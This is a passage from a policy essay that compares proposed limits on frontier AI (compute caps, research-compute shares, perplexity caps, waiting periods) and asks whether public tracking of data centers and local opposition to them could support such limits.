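| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 2.8 × 10^23 | 2.6 |
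| 10-fold | Ho and colleagues, median of direct estimates | 10^23 | 2 |

The rate may also be rising. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which uses the same method as Ho and colleagues, has grown about 90% faster since April 2024. That growth reflects larger training runs as well as better methods. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026)).

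If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, a sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold, and two years of erosion would happen in one. This is far from certain. METR reports that much of the evidence it could not publish has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it.

A regulator could set the limit in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. Such a limit would not weaken as algorithms improve. But somebody would have to announce the adjustment each year, and after two years the highest and lowest rates of improvement in the table give adjustments that differ more than 40-fold.

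### Limits on chips and on research

The public could most easily check compliance with a cap on total capacity, meaning the number of chips or gigawatts that a company, a country or the world may have. Epoch AI's database already measures roughly that. MIRI's draft would have governments locate existing chips and track new ones, but it limits how many may be kept together outside monitored sites and what people may train with them, rather than the total. The United States already restricts which countries can buy advanced chips, and Amodei wants to keep those controls, but they are meant to hold back rivals, not limit the world's total.

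A cap on total compute would restrict all uses alike, including a hospital's chatbot as much as a frontier training run. It would also become less effective over time. Scher and Thiergart estimate yearly gains of about threefold from algorithms and 1.3-fold from hardware, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips.

Dean and Larsen would instead limit the share of its compute that a company uses to make its models more capable, including both training and the many experiments researchers run to find better methods. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), an earlier post they wrote with Lifland, Halstead and others, suggests, for example, requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety work, and to publish the code and results of the safety work. This would leave at most 5% for everything else.

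This kind of limit has the advantage of slowing the erosion itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how AI software improves:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to improving capabilities from 66% to 20%, as in Dean and Larsen's example, and keeps the same staff. In this model, its software would improve at 58% of the previous rate, or at 31% if the share were cut to 5%. The true slowdown might be greater, because AI agents now do part of the labour and also need compute.

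Tadepalli also uses the model to question METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If Anthropic increased its research compute as its researchers became more productive, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This result favours limits on research compute, though the model's exponents are one forecaster's assumption rather than a measurement.

Any limit on the share of compute used for research has a loophole, because a company can lower that share by building more data centers. If it doubled its total compute and used all the new chips for customers, its research share would fall from 66% to 33% even if it cancelled no experiments.

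### Limits on speed

Other proposals limit how fast AI improves rather than how capable it becomes. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) asked companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work could keep up. Two months earlier, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not say what pace the tools should enforce.

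A speed limit on compute could cap how much the largest training runs grow each year. They have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Efficiency has also improved two- to sixfold a year, so effective compute has grown 10- to 30-fold. If governments froze the size of the largest runs, effective compute would still grow two- to sixfold a year. The freeze would remove only about half to 70% of the growth, measured in doublings. It would remove more if Gundlach and colleagues are right that many efficiency gains depend on scale.

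#### Capability as the trigger

Compute is only a proxy for capability, so some people would limit capability directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to use perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). As Kaplan describes the plan, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

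A limit on loss would weaken much less than a limit on compute as algorithms improve, because a more efficient algorithm lowers the loss and brings the company closer to the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who finds the measure "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code or solve science problems. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much this matters using 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. A cap on perplexity could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result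 also holds for the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov isn't sure of.

Companies might also cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, as Ivanov notes, but could be arbitrarily capable.

Lifland and colleagues propose that governments measure capability with a combined score, such as Epoch AI's index, and adjust the compute shares accordingly. But two models with the same score may not be equally dangerous, because a single score can hide differences in specific abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall score predicted, and worse on a test that uses images.

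In the long run, Lifland and colleagues would rather limit risk directly, with outside assessors and a rule such as "less than 1% existential risk per month", which would allow up to about 11% a year. This is the closest counterpart to a temperature goal because it limits the harm rather than the activity that causes it. But they admit that such assessments are subjective, and they want simpler limits first. Lifland now prefers caps on research compute to the rules Amodei favours, which would block models at certain capability levels.

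#### Waiting periods

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. He wants to prevent AI models from building their own successors without people involved. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested this in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland found that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, but he used the same group's model, so his result is not independent. Anthropic's other recent concession,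 postponing its next pretraining run by six weeks, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by these estimates his own proposal would gain a few months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticizes the 14-day wait. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude will come before the critical point, so the waits would total only 12 weeks. Lifland and colleagues suggest a wait of perhaps nine months.

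Better algorithms don't weaken a waiting period, because it is measured in days. To check it, a tracker would need to know when a company finished training a model and when its researchers began to use it, and neither date is public.

### An AI compute gap report under two limits

An AI compute gap report could compare companies' plans with a cap on the compute used in a single training run, or with a limit on the share of compute spent on capabilities. For example, a company might plan a training run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the size one outside analyst guessed for Anthropic's next model, and plan to spend 66% of its compute on capabilities.

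If the limit were a cap on the compute used in a single run, the report's first table would list every large run that companies plan for the next two years. Each entry would give the expected compute with a range, the likely start date and the evidence. A second table would give the cap for each year, with any adjustment for better algorithms. The headline figure would be the number of runs above the cap or the size of the largest run. Public evidence could fill very little of the first table.

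With a limit on research shares, the report would mostly collect company accounts. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing one every two weeks. They say each should give the share of compute used for each purpose, the rates for converting different chips into one unit, and an estimate of the error. It should also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says do not improve capabilities, so that readers could judge whether the company had classified them honestly. An auditor would check the underlying logs.

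Anthropic expects the compute breakdown it already publishes to shift if companies agree to slow down. But all these accounts cover the recent past. Measuring a gap between planned compute and a limit would also require companies to declare how they will divide their compute next year.

| Limit | The company's plan | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP per run (MIRI) | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 1,500 times the limit |
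| The same cap after two years of cuts to offset sixfold gains | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 54,000 times |
| 10^26 FLOP per run | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 15 times |
| 20% of compute for capabilities | 66% | 3.3 times |
| 5% of compute for capabilities | 66% | 13 times |

Every row uses the same plans. By comparison, switching the Production Gap Report's limit from 1.5 °C to 2 °C lowers its 2025 headline figure from 2.2 times the limit to about 1.8 times.

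Errors in the estimates hardly matter when the cap is very low. If the run were a quarter of the estimated size, it would still be 375 times MIRI's limit. But a minister would learn very little from such a headline, because every frontier model of the past two years would be far above the cap, and a company that halved its plans would still be at 750 times the cap.

A cap near the current frontier would distinguish better between companies, but errors in the compute estimates could then determine whether a model appears to be over the cap. The same analyst's two estimates for Anthropic's Opus 4 models were 3 × 10^26 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the first would put them at three times the limit and the second 30% below it.

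### Would an agreed limit be enough?

Climate limits involve disputed judgments too. Governments settled on 1.5 °C by negotiation, and the size of the production gap depends heavily on which scenarios the analysts use. So perhaps a limit on AI compute only has to be a number that governments accept, even if it doesn't mark a natural danger level. Arms-control treaties have limited warheads this way, although nobody can calculate how much each warhead raises the risk of war.

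If governments adopted MIRI's cap, a tracker with good data could count the training runs above it without knowing how dangerous they were. But the choice of limit would affect the conclusion more than it does for fossil fuels. The judgments in the climate figures change the size of the gap, but planned production is too high for 1.5 °C in the median scenario, in the IEA's scenario and across the middle half of the scenarios that the analysts kept. For AI, a different choice of limit can move the same company from above the limit to well below it.

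There is also no agreement that limits AI compute. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the treaty they propose does not yet exist, and Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Existing laws impose duties on companies that cross certain compute thresholds, but do not forbid crossing them. A tracker could count the planned models above these thresholds, but it could not fairly call the total a gap, because a company that crosses a threshold and fulfils its duties has broken no promise.

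Even an agreed cap would need continual adjustment. Unlike a 1.5 °C limit, which will mean the same in 2035 as it did in 2015, a cap of 10^24 FLOP could lose most of its effect before a treaty's first review conference as AI methods become more efficient. Governments could let a technical body adjust the cap, as MIRI proposes, much as they rely on the IPCC for climate science. But climate scientists work largely from public measurements, while the technical body would need to know how efficient each company's newest methods are, which is the kind of information Anthropic removed from METR's report.

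Limits on research shares and waiting periods would need less adjustment, but outsiders cannot check them without the companies' help. Outsiders can check data center capacity fairly well, but of all the candidates it is the least closely related to danger.

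## Would public tracking help a campaign to limit frontier AI?

Without an agreed limit on compute, nobody can use a tracker to show that a company plans too much of it. Campaigners could still use the data to influence decisions about particular data centers. By one count, local opponents blocked or delayed 120 American projects in the first half of 2026. But most of them want to protect their water and land and keep their electricity bills down, and few say they are trying to stop advanced AI.

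### Who would use the data?

| Decision | Who makes it | What they need to know | What free trackers of planned sites offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning and permits | Local officials, sometimes voters | Who is behind a project and how large it will be, before the vote | Little, because Epoch AI adds a site only once construction has started |
| Grid connections | Utilities and state regulators | Which requests are duplicates | Little, because applicants' names are often confidential |
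| Tax breaks | State and local politicians | What the project costs and who benefits | Estimated cost, and sometimes the user |
| Loans and investment | Banks and investors | How likely the project is to fail | Construction progress |
| An international agreement | Governments | How much capacity each country has and is building | A rough baseline, weakest for China |

The free trackers are least useful in zoning disputes, where opponents have had most of their success. Uptime Institute (2026) reports that protesters usually get a project cancelled while the developer is still buying land or seeking planning approval. In the cases it describes from early 2026, nobody had yet invested in physical infrastructure. By the time Epoch AI lists a site, residents have probably lost their best chance to stop it.

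Developers and their investors can use such information too, for example to look for counties where opposition is weak. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, publishes totals of disrupted projects but sells the data on individual projects.

### How many projects have opponents stopped?

Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* values the projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in 2025 at $152 billion. Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot* cites a Bloomberg report of at least 48 projects worth roughly $156 billion, which is probably a revision of the same count.

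The pace then rose sharply. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in three months. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 that quarter, according to Fortune (2026). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, but those 45 amounted to more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in that quarter.

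These totals include projects that may still go ahead. Data Center Watch used language models and human analysts to compile its first report, in 2025. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, points out that permit procedures or rule changes caused many of the delays listed in that report. Several of the "blocked" projects had met no local opposition, and their developers had withdrawn them and proposed something similar nearby.

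*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez 2026), a study for the climate consultancy Carbon Direct, uses a stricter test. It counts only projects that were at least 100 MW or that the developer said were for AI, and only if opposition led directly to a denial, a political reversal or a stall. This excludes projects that failed for other reasons, such as trouble getting a grid connection. From January 2024 to mid-May 2026, 46 projects in 20 states met the test. Developers withdrew 20 of them before a vote, and 14 were only stalled. The study's breakdowns don't quite add up to 46, and it drew partly on Data Center Watch, so it is only a partial check on the larger counts.

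Carbon Direct, since renamed Relae, counted 16 projects stopped in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Seven were formally denied, four were stopped by zoning bans and five were withdrawn (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments therefore stopped 11 of the 16, compared with about ten of the 46 in the earlier study, so officials seem to have become much more willing to refuse projects.

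| Period | Source of the count | Projects | Announced investment | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | At least 48 | $152–156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| January 2024 – May 2026 | Gutierrez | 46 | $137–172 billion | Large or AI projects cancelled, withdrawn or stalled by opposition |
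| July–September 2026 | Relae | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

The dollar figures are a poor guide to lost computing capacity. Only 15 of the 46 projects in Gutierrez's study disclosed their power, totaling about 8.2 GW. At the typical cost Epoch AI gives, $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, those 15 alone would cost about $246 billion. That is more than the announced value of all 46, so the announced sums probably leave out most of the chips.

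The opposition looks more important when measured by power. The 8.2 GW is about two fifths of the total power of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. Some of that capacity might never have been built even without opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports an estimate that up to half of the projects due to open in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment.

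Where projects are cancelled also matters for anyone concerned about frontier AI. Most of the 2025 cancellations were in the area of PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, and Texas had none, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. So for most of this period, opponents were winning outside Texas, the state with the most sites in Epoch AI's database.

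### What happened when plans became public

Gutierrez profiles seven of the disputes, and secrecy was a large part of the argument in most of them. In Franklin Township, Indiana, Google had hidden its involvement for nearly six months by using a company called Deep Meadow Ventures. A resident's request for public records led a local reporter to identify Google in July 2025. Crowds then protested at two public meetings, and Google withdrew minutes before the decisive council vote. Because it withdrew, Google could apply again after three months instead of the year it would have had to wait after a denial.

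In Peculiar, Missouri, aldermen unanimously approved rezoning for a data center in April 2024. Residents then learned about a confidentiality agreement between the city, the developer and an unnamed customer. Six months later the same aldermen unanimously removed data centers from the zoning code. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters replaced all four council members who had approved an Amazon site, and a court later ruled the permit illegal.

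Opponents of a proposed gas plant in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, used new information about its effects. The developer wanted to build the 3,500 MW plant beside its data centers. Three days before the county board voted in April 2025, an environmental law group released a Harvard study estimating that the plant's pollution would cause $625 million in healthcare costs. Residents cited the figure repeatedly at the hearing. The board refused to let the developer withdraw its rezoning request, then denied it six to one.

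Residents in these cases relied on records requests, local reporters and lawyers. Gutierrez doesn't credit a national tracker in any of the seven profiles. But most of the disputes were largely over before Epoch AI launched its hub in November 2025, so we can't tell from them whether the hub would have helped. Judging by these cases, a useful tracker would publish a project's real owner, its eventual user, and its full size, including its power plant.

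News of a nearby project can also be enough to make officials act. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several places that restricted data centers before anyone had proposed one there. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion site in a neighbouring Minnesota town. Harpersville, Alabama, paused development for six months after developers approached nearby communities. Independence County, Arkansas, has a moratorium until 2031 because of its limited water supply. A public map of proposed data centers would give other towns the same warning if it included projects still at the land-buying stage.

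### Moratoria and ballot measures

On 3 November 2026, the side that favoured limiting data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Voters approved five full bans (three in Ohio), twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria in Maine. They also rejected four proposals to rezone land for data centers in Wilmington, Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

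The result is lopsided but less sweeping than it sounds, because nine of the 40 measures were non-binding and all 41 were local. The votes also presumably took place mainly where data centers were already controversial.

State governments have gone more slowly. Politicians in 14 states proposed moratoria in early 2026. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium by executive order. The order pauses state environmental permits for new large data centers for up to a year while regulators write standards. Hochul also wants to repeal sales tax exemptions for massive data centers, according to WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium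 on data centers* (2026) notes that the state had not attracted the biggest data centers.

Texas may matter more, partly because companies are building for frontier AI there now. By early August, Governor Greg Abbott had ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit, according to Data Center Watch. If the audit revealed which requests for power were duplicates, it would fill one of the largest gaps in the public record.

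### Why people object

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area in March 2026, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant there. In response to an open question in April about their reasons, half of the data center opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Pollution, including noise, was mentioned by 16%. About a fifth were concerned about local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share about costs, such as higher utility bills.

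Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI itself. Government Technology reports that 12% of opponents feared AI would take people's jobs, though this figure may be slightly off, since its figure for pollution differs slightly from Gallup's. Fear of losing jobs is different from fear of losing control of very capable systems, which probably only a small share of opponents mentioned.

The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) had similar results from more than 3,200 adults. Opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". But when the researchers listed five factors, including AI development, and asked how far each had influenced people's opinion, almost 80% of opponents said that all five had. AI seems to be part of most people's thinking, though few mention it first.

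Records of actual disputes are similar. Gutierrez used a language model to help classify nearly 500 documents from the seven cases, and sorted the objections into five groups: infrastructure, conservation, health, energy costs and lack of transparency. None is about what AI might do. The research service Heatmap Pro separately analyzed press reports on contested projects in 2025 and found that water came up in more than 40% of cases, more often than energy use or electricity prices.

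Because opponents have these motives, companies can win many of them over without giving up any compute. They can install cooling that uses less water, pay for grid upgrades or compensate residents. The University of Virginia researchers asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds, and the median answer was $10,000. Paying that to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million, less than 1% of the cost of a 1 GW site. Hypothetical answers are unreliable, and 22% of these people wanted more than $1 million or would not accept any sum. Still, a company could probably afford to buy a lot of support.

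Public opinion of data centers may also keep changing. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that views worsened between January and September, but that many people are still unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them.

### Could campaigners against frontier AI use this opposition?

A campaign to limit frontier AI and a group protecting its aquifer can both want to stop the same data center, but the group is likely to drop its opposition if the developer offers a dry cooling system, which would use much less water. New York's moratorium is similarly limited from the campaign's point of view, because once the state has written its standards, companies that meet them can build.

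MIRI's draft treaty is the clearest plan for using a record of data centers to halt frontier AI. The treaty's inspectors could start from a public list of the largest sites and compare it with each government's declaration. It is less clear how much groups that want a halt already use public trackers in their campaigns. Some demonstrations do oppose both AI and data centers, such as one in New York in October 2026 that is pictured in Johnson's article.

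A tracker could help such campaigners choose which projects to oppose. Opponents have contested hundreds of projects, but many of these would have served ordinary cloud customers, and stopping them would do little to limit frontier AI. Epoch AI names the likely user of most large sites it covers, so campaigners could concentrate on the few that matter to them. They would need to be careful about sites where Epoch AI marks the user as speculative, because accusing the wrong company would damage their credibility.

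Joining local opponents also has drawbacks. If campaigners argued about water when they cared only about AI, residents might feel used when they found out. An honest campaign would have to state its real reasons and accept that some allies will settle with developers.

### Why build a record now?

Frontier AI depends on a small number of very large sites. The 99 data centers Epoch AI tracks hold an estimated 46% of the world's working AI capacity. The four largest planned sites it listed in November would together have about 7.6 GW of IT power by 2028, almost half as much as all 99 have now. A small team can watch four construction sites closely, which no one could do with the world's oil wells. Large sites also take a year or more to build, so governments negotiating an agreement would see much of the coming capacity while it was still under construction.

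A baseline would be most valuable if governments ever agreed on a limit. If they froze each country's capacity at its current level, for example, every government would have a reason to exaggerate its capacity so that it could build more. A record that outsiders made before the talks would be much harder to manipulate than declarations made during them. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using satellite images as one independent check on commitments under a future AI agreement.

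Some of this work could wait, because satellite companies keep old images that analysts can buy later. But permits and company web pages disappear, and it is harder to find out years afterwards which chips a building held. The baseline would also need to include big data centers that aren't yet used for AI. Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional data center in 2017 and only switched to frontier AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt, so a list of AI sites from 2024 would have missed it.

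The public can easily overestimate how complete such a record is, though. At its launch, Epoch AI's hub covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, but TechSpot reported that roughly 15% was the share it had *missed*. A politician who believed that would have thought the hub nearly complete.

### Objections to publishing

A public ranking of the largest data centers could encourage the race it is meant to restrain. The Federation of American Scientists lists AI companies among the potential users of satellite images, because they want to follow their competitors' progress. But the companies can buy much more detailed data from SemiAnalysis, so a free database tells them little. A ranking is more likely to influence politicians and newspapers. Opponents of moratoria already argue that blocking data centers cedes ground to China, and a chart of national totals would give them figures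 to cite. The host could reduce this risk by publishing capacity without rankings, and by stating how much Chinese capacity it probably can't see.

Someone could also use published locations to plan an attack. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports that a drone strike hit a data center in Vladimir. But a country at war has its own satellites and spies, and the address of a site that covers hundreds of hectares is hardly a secret. A lone saboteur might learn more from the details a tracker publishes. Epoch AI's image viewer, for example, has outlined the power plant at Abilene and the backup generators at an Amazon site in Mississippi. A tracker needs to count such equipment to estimate a site's power, but as a simple precaution it could leave the equipment unlabeled on its public map.

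Companies may respond to tracking by hiding more. They already use shell companies and confidentiality agreements, though some states now restrict such agreements between developers and officials. They could also put cooling equipment indoors or split a large site into several smaller ones. But a gigawatt of cooling is hard to hide, even if a company can keep its name secret for a few months, and splitting up a site costs money and makes large training runs less efficient. Gutierrez's cases also suggest that secrecy often backfires, but this evidence is weaker because the study includes only projects that failed or stalled. It would leave out a project whose developer kept its name secret until the building was finished and faced no protest.

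Developers may also build somewhere else. According to Daniel Aldrich of Northeastern University, "Developers facing organized resistance don't stop building: They relocate." This is the same problem as leakage in fossil fuels, and a local campaign can't solve it.

Relocation may also shift the burden to people who are less able to resist. Only two of the 46 projects in Gutierrez's study were in areas that pass the US Environmental Protection Agency's threshold for a high concentration of low-income residents. Poorer communities may lack the lawyers and the time to fight. But the study has no comparison group, so the reason could also be that developers proposed fewer projects there.

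Tracking could help somewhat when developers relocate. Campaigners could use a national database to follow a developer from one county to the next and warn the second county, and an international one to do the same across borders. Opposition is also spreading abroad. DCD's *Two days of anti-data center protests planned across Europe* describes a campaign that is following the American midterms with its own days of action. Opposition is unlikely to reach the Gulf states, where residents have much less say over what their governments build. Only governments that control the supply of chips could do much about sites there.

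The hardest objection to answer is that data centers may matter less than the campaign assumes. Better algorithms let companies reach the same capability with less compute each year, so delaying one site may do little to slow a company. A company that lost a planned site could also keep its training runs and cut back its service to customers, since even a run of 10^27 FLOP needs only about 400 MW for 100 days. Blocking a data center might therefore make AI more expensive to use long before it made frontier models less capable.

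A general compute shortage would still slow frontier research, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Companies also can't keep turning customers away, because customers' money pays for the next site. A campaign against buildings would probably slow frontier AI somewhat, but inefficiently, with ordinary users bearing most of the burden. Limits on training or research would do more to restrict the most capable models, though they are much harder to check.

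### Who should run the tracker?

| Host | What it gains | What it loses | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research institute | Tips and corrections from industry, trust on several sides | It can't compel anyone to report | Epoch AI |
| Commercial firm | Income to pay for images and staff | The public can't check the details | Data Center Watch, SemiAnalysis |
| Campaign group | Volunteers, local knowledge, freedom to propose a limit | Trust of companies and many officials | The early fossil fuel registry |
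| Government | Legal power to demand data | Trust abroad, and continuity after an election | The US reporting rule of 2023 |
| International body | Standing with many governments | Speed, and any country that refuses to join | None yet for AI |

An industry expert corrected the entry for Prometheus in the data center hub run by Epoch AI, a neutral research institute. The expert would have been less likely to help an organisation that wanted to close the site. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, justifies the hub by saying that insiders already have a lot of proprietary data and "many people do not", a reason people can accept whatever their views on AI.

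Neutrality can limit how much an institute helps a campaign. An institute that depends on companies for tips or money may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses them. It also can't say how much compute is too much without taking a side. Campaigners would have to compare the institute's data with a limit themselves, under their own name.

A campaign group would be better than an institute at finding early proposals. The 843 local groups on Data Center Watch's list include people who read planning notices, attend county meetings and file records requests, and their reports could cover the period before construction starts. Officials would be right to treat those reports with some caution, since opponents have a reason to exaggerate. In Monroe County, Georgia, opponents of one data center objected to a confidentiality agreement that turned out to concern a different project. An institute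 could accept tips from such groups and publish only what a document or image confirmed.

Governments could learn far more than either, including who uses the chips. But many want data centers and have promised developers secrecy. In Pittsylvania County, economic development staff dealt with the developer in closed sessions for months before anyone filed a public document. An official register also depends on who wins elections, as the American reporting rule did. People who fear a government's intentions will not accept its figures about a rival or about itself.

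An international body would have the best standing to report on both the United States and China. But governments would have to create it first, and the fossil fuel registry's search for a UN host is discouraging. Until then, an institute could keep its methods and old versions of its data public, so that an official body could later check the baseline and take it over.
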